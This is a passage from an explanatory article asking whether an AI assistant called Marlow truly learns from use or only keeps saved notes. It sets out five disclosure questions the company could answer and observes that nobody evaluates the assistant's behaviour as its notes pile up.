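The tests also can't show whether the company saves chats to train a future model. The terms permit it, and the company could later fine-tune a model of its own. The company could accurately advertise that "Marlow keeps notes on how you work," but the claim that "Marlow's model learns how you work" would be unsupported and, for the habit the tester taught it, almost certainly false.

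### Five disclosures that would settle it

The company could resolve most of this uncertainty by answering five questions. Jackson and colleagues answered all of them for Cursor's Composer in a short public post. Marlow's answers might look like this:

| Question | A possible answer for Marlow |
|---|---|
| Do the weights change with use? | No, only saved notes change |
| Whose data causes the change? | Each user's own chats |
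| Who receives it? | Only that user |
| How often? | After any chat |
| Does the company repeat its evaluations? | When it changes the model, but not when notes change |

A business customer would learn from Marlow's last answer that the company checks the model it rents, but that nobody checks how the assistant behaves after a year of accumulated notes. None of the outside tests could reveal this.
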